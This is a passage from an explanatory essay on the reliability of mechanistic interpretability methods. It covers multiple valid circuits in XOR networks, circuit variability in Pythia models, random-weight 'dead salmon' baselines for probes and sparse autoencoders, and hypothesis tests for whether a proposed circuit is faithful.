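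A language model wrote candidate models as computer code, and an automated search kept refining the ones that best predicted the units' activity. In a first search, the team let the code take almost any form. In a second, they specified which connections exist, but not how strong they are or whether they excite or inhibit. Both searches used three patterns of motion, and the team held back a fourth to test the finished models.

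Activity in the simulation ranges from 0 to 1. The connectivity error in the table measures how much the model and the true circuit differ in how strongly each unit influences the others, with zero meaning a perfect match.

| Model | Prediction error, familiar patterns | Prediction error, new pattern | Connectivity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free search, best model | 0.00005 | 0.13995 | 8.33 |
| Free search, median of top 50 | 0.00009 | 0.00833 | 7.58 |
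| Search with wiring, best model | 0.00001 | 0.00027 | 0.26 |
| Search with wiring, median of top 50 | 0.00004 | 0.00030 | 0.34 |

Accuracy on familiar patterns was a poor indicator of whether a model had the right mechanism. The best model from the free search made almost no errors on these patterns, but it missed most of the first layer's influence on the second. Instead, it included connections within the second layer that did not exist, so it partly predicted those units' activity from their own past activity.

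On the new pattern, that model's error rose almost 3,000-fold. Lueckmann and colleagues therefore treat accuracy on new stimuli as a strong sign that a model has the right mechanism. But in their free search, the top 50 models had a median error on the new pattern 17 times lower than that of the best-scoring model, and their median connectivity error was still almost as large as that model's.

Supplying the wiring corrected most of the errors, partly because the second layer has no internal connections and the search could no longer include any. The search also correctly inferred the sign and relative strength of the connections from the first layer to the second, which the wiring did not specify.

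The team also ran the true circuit's equations without the visual input. The equations predicted activity less accurately than a baseline that assumed activity would stay at its recent average, so anyone choosing between the two by prediction error would have rejected the true circuit.

### Every circuit in a tiny network

A new stimulus showed which zebrafish model was wrong. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for explanations that the usual interpretability tests can't tell apart, using networks small enough to search exhaustively.

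Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it could check for "first but not second" and for "second but not first", and accept either. The team searched in both of the directions that interpretability researchers usually take:

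1. *Circuit first.* They ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then labelled the neurons in each circuit with logical operations that were consistent with their activations. Each circuit had 536 consistent sets of labels on average, or about 45,500 in total.
2. *Algorithm first.* They took two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate steps. A match had to pass a swap test like the one in InterpBench's training, with the output changing as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed, with 159 perfect matches between them.

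One neuron can have two labels. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when only one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if the researcher counts anything above 0.2 as "on", and AND if the cut-off is 0.6. Either label is acceptable if the labels of later neurons are consistent with it.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. The 910,000 figure is an underestimate, because the team skipped circuits that left out less than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit with one interpretation.

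These totals exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by a single idle neuron count as two explanations, though most people would call them one. The different algorithms are harder to dismiss, because they are conflicting descriptions of the intermediate steps.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so it is also unusually easy to explain in several ways. A language model can receive far more varied prompts, which give a researcher more chances to rule explanations out. The number of explanations fell when the team trained a network on more functions at once, up to four. The same effect might reduce the number in a language model, whose components serve many tasks. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still had many explanations, with 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

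If an ordinary model contains several circuits that work equally well, scoring a discovery method against one hand-found circuit will count edges found only in the others as false positives. InterpBench's strict training reduces this risk.

### Different edges, same behaviour

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, agree that one model can yield many circuits but argue that these may all describe the same mechanism. They tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. After a sequence such as A B C D, some other words, and then A B C again, the model should predict D. They kept the task the same but drew the words from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, or from a mixture of all four. They ran ACDC on three fresh samples for each of these five conditions in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

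In the largest model, drawing a new sample of words changed the circuit almost as much as switching bands did. Two circuits from different bands shared only 36.6% of their combined edges on average, and two from the same band shared only 38.5%. The low overlap between bands therefore doesn't by itself show that the model handles rare and common words differently.

The circuits were much more alike in performance. On average, they lost only two or three percentage points of accuracy on words from other bands. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy. Heads with known roles in copying were concentrated in the part of the circuit shared by all five conditions.

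The team trained small transformers on a task with two rules to check that their tests could detect a real difference in mechanism. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy an answer from the prompt or use a table it had memorised. The team kept six models in which separate ablations had confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated runs on the same rule. The edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

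This control makes the study good evidence that two circuits can differ in their edges without reflecting different mechanisms. Some of the other evidence is weaker:

- The paper reports that edges specific to one band helped other bands 81–97% as much as their own. But in every model, the gain on their own band equals the whole gap between the edges common to all five conditions and the full circuit. The added edges may therefore include many that several bands share, which would naturally help the other bands too.
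- Swapping internal activations between bands transferred the answer at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. However, this figure comes from the layer where swapping worked best, which was layer 21 of 24 in the largest model. By then the model may already have found the answer, so the result shows that the bands store answers in the same form, not that they reach them in the same way.
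- The average accuracy hides an imbalance. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on more common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored only 72% on rarer words.

Makou and colleagues attribute the imbalance to size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. That is plausible, and the imbalance reversed in four of the five models on a second task, subject–verb agreement. Even if size explains the imbalance, the smaller circuits lacked something the rarer words needed.

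The study addresses only part of the concern that the XOR networks raised, by showing that circuits with different edges can have the same mechanism. But in the XOR networks, even a single circuit was consistent with several algorithms, and comparing edges or accuracy wouldn't reveal that.

### Samples, settings and level of detail

The same 75 circuits show how much a discovery method's results can vary between runs. In the smallest Pythia model, 68–73% of the edges found for a band appeared in all three runs, compared with only 21–27% in the largest. Yet a circuit's accuracy on test prompts from another sample was 99–102% of its accuracy on prompts from its own. Makou and colleagues recommend running the method at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

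The circuits also depended on ACDC's threshold, and moving it to the next value the team had tried changed the circuit's size by a factor of two or three. Changing the method affected the circuit's performance more than changing the threshold did. ACDC and EAP-IG circuits of the same size shared 28–60% of their combined edges, depending on the model. In the largest model, the ACDC circuits had an accuracy of 88% and the EAP-IG circuits 2%, although the two methods had performed about equally well on InterpBench. Makou and colleagues point out that EAP-IG scores each edge separately, so its top edges may not connect into a working circuit.

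Researchers can also test the same circuit at different levels of detail. If a method selects five of a head's 200 outgoing edges, an edge-level test restores only those five, while a component-level test restores all 200, including the 195 that the method rejected. For the edges common to all five conditions, testing by component rather than by edge raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. Makou and colleagues say most circuit studies test by component, which can make a very incomplete circuit look almost perfect.

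### The dead salmon

In all these studies, the network had at least learned the behaviour the researchers were trying to explain. In 2009, Bennett, Miller and Wolford tested a standard analysis on a dead salmon, which had no brain activity. They put the salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. The analysis found parts of the salmon's scan that were significantly related to the task.

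The error came from not correcting for multiple comparisons. A brain scan consists of thousands of small blocks called voxels, and the analysis tests each one. If a researcher tests 50,000 voxels containing only noise and accepts any result with a p-value below 0.001, about 50 voxels will pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests, so to keep the chance of any false result below 5%, each voxel would need a p-value below 0.000001.

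In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability has a similar problem. In one example, they gave BERT, an early language model, random weights and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several directions in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, also predicted whether the review was positive better than chance. The paper cites a proof that existing methods for matching an algorithm to a network can, in general, find a match even when the network is random.

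The comparison with the salmon is imperfect because the salmon's voxels contained only noise, so correcting for multiple comparisons solves the problem. A random transformer still processes the sentence, and different words produce different activations. A probe can learn that the activations for "terrible" go with bad reviews, and this will hold on new sentences. Because the correlation is real, a stricter p-value won't stop researchers from wrongly crediting it to something the model learned.

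Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Heap and colleagues found that these autoencoders return apparently interpretable features even from randomly initialised transformers, and that automated scores did not distinguish trained transformers from random ones (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). Such scores often depend on whether a language model can describe a feature and then predict where it will be active. A feature that responds to one particular word would easily score well, and a random transformer could well have such features. A clear description is therefore weak evidence that a model learned a feature or uses it.

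### Comparing with random weights

The salmon paper proposes running the same method on copies of the network with random weights. Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the score for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, and let $T_1, \dots, T_B$ be the scores for $B$ random copies. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

where the numerator counts how many random copies score at least as well as the trained network, plus one.

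Méloux and colleagues tried this with 20 random copies. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, probes on the middle layers did do significantly better, so the test doesn't reject every finding.

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. A layer can pass at the usual 5% level only if it beats every copy, which leaves no margin to correct for testing several layers. A Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers would require at least 239 copies. The result for sentiment is therefore weak evidence that BERT's training added nothing, especially since the advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers.

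Researchers also have to decide which parts of a model to randomise. In a test of whether Pythia-160M represents the locations of places, researchers randomised the transformer's layers but kept its trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. The embeddings already contained some geographical information, so keeping them let the researchers measure what the later layers added. The final trained layers outperformed the randomised ones.

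Méloux and colleagues call passing this kind of test "a very low bar". Passing shows that a result depends on training, but not that the explanation is correct. For example, all 85 perfect XOR circuits have the same accuracy, so a test based on accuracy would give them all the same p-value. A probe that passes may also be detecting information that the model never uses.

### Five tests for a circuit

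A different comparison keeps the trained weights and asks whether a proposed circuit is special within its own model. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed five tests of this kind. The first three describe an ideal circuit, and the last two set a lower standard:

1. *Equivalence.* Run the circuit and the full model on the same prompts and count how often each scores higher. The circuit fails if there is significant evidence that it wins less than 40% or more than 60% of the time.
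2. *Independence.* Remove the circuit and run what is left. If the remainder's scores still vary with the full model's from prompt to prompt, some of the relevant information lies outside the circuit, and it fails.
3. *Minimality.* Remove one edge from the circuit and measure the change in its score. Then add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and measure that change. Repeat this with many random paths. If an original edge matters no more than most of the added ones, it is unnecessary, and the circuit fails.
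4. *Sufficiency.* Draw 100 random circuits of a chosen size. The proposed circuit passes if it is significantly likely to reproduce the model's behaviour better than at least 90% of such circuits.
5. *Partial necessity.* Remove the proposed circuit, then remove random circuits of the same size instead. It passes if removing it does more damage than removing at least 90% of the random ones.

The team applied the tests to two compiled transformers and to four circuits found by hand. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, much like the copying task above, and the docstring circuit completes Python documentation. Both come from small transformers, while the circuits for indirect objects and Greater-Than come from GPT-2 small. The table shows the results of the first three tests.

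| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled, fraction of "x" tokens | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Compiled, reversing a list | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Both compiled circuits passed every test, which suggests that the tests can recognise a correct circuit, at least in an unusually tidy model. The failures are harder to interpret because the equivalence test counts how often a circuit outscores the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that scores slightly below the model on every prompt will therefore fail, while one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half will pass.

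A circuit can also pass the first three tests because there was too little data to detect a fault, since each test assumes that the circuit is good until the evidence shows otherwise. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a fault. Their minimality test applies the Bonferroni correction across all the edges. The correction makes a false discovery less likely in the salmon's case, but here it makes an unnecessary edge harder to detect. In a circuit of 1,000 edges, each edge would need a p-value below 0.00005 to count as unnecessary.

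The circuits from GPT-2 small failed the minimality test. The team could remove about half the edges from the Greater-Than circuit and about a fifth from the indirect object identification circuit with little effect on how well each matched the model. This supports Conmy and colleagues' warning that hand-found circuits probably contain edges that do nothing.

All four hand-found circuits did better on sufficiency. Those for indirect objects and Greater-Than beat random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the other two beat random circuits containing 30%. Beating the 90% circuits is easier than it sounds, because if a task needs 68 particular edges, a random circuit that includes each edge with a probability of 90% will contain all 68 less than 0.1% of the time. Beating random circuits also doesn't rule out a dead-salmon result, because some edges in a random network will matter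 more to its output than others.

In the test of partial necessity, removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing random edges from outside it. However, the docstring circuit no longer passed when the random edges came from the whole model.

On the indirect-object and Greater-Than tasks, Shi and colleagues found that replacing every signal in the model with its value from a corrupted prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit's signals. This may be because replacing everything makes the model behave as it normally would on the corrupted prompt, while replacing only the circuit mixes signals from two prompts. The effect disappeared when they replaced the signals with zeros instead. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.
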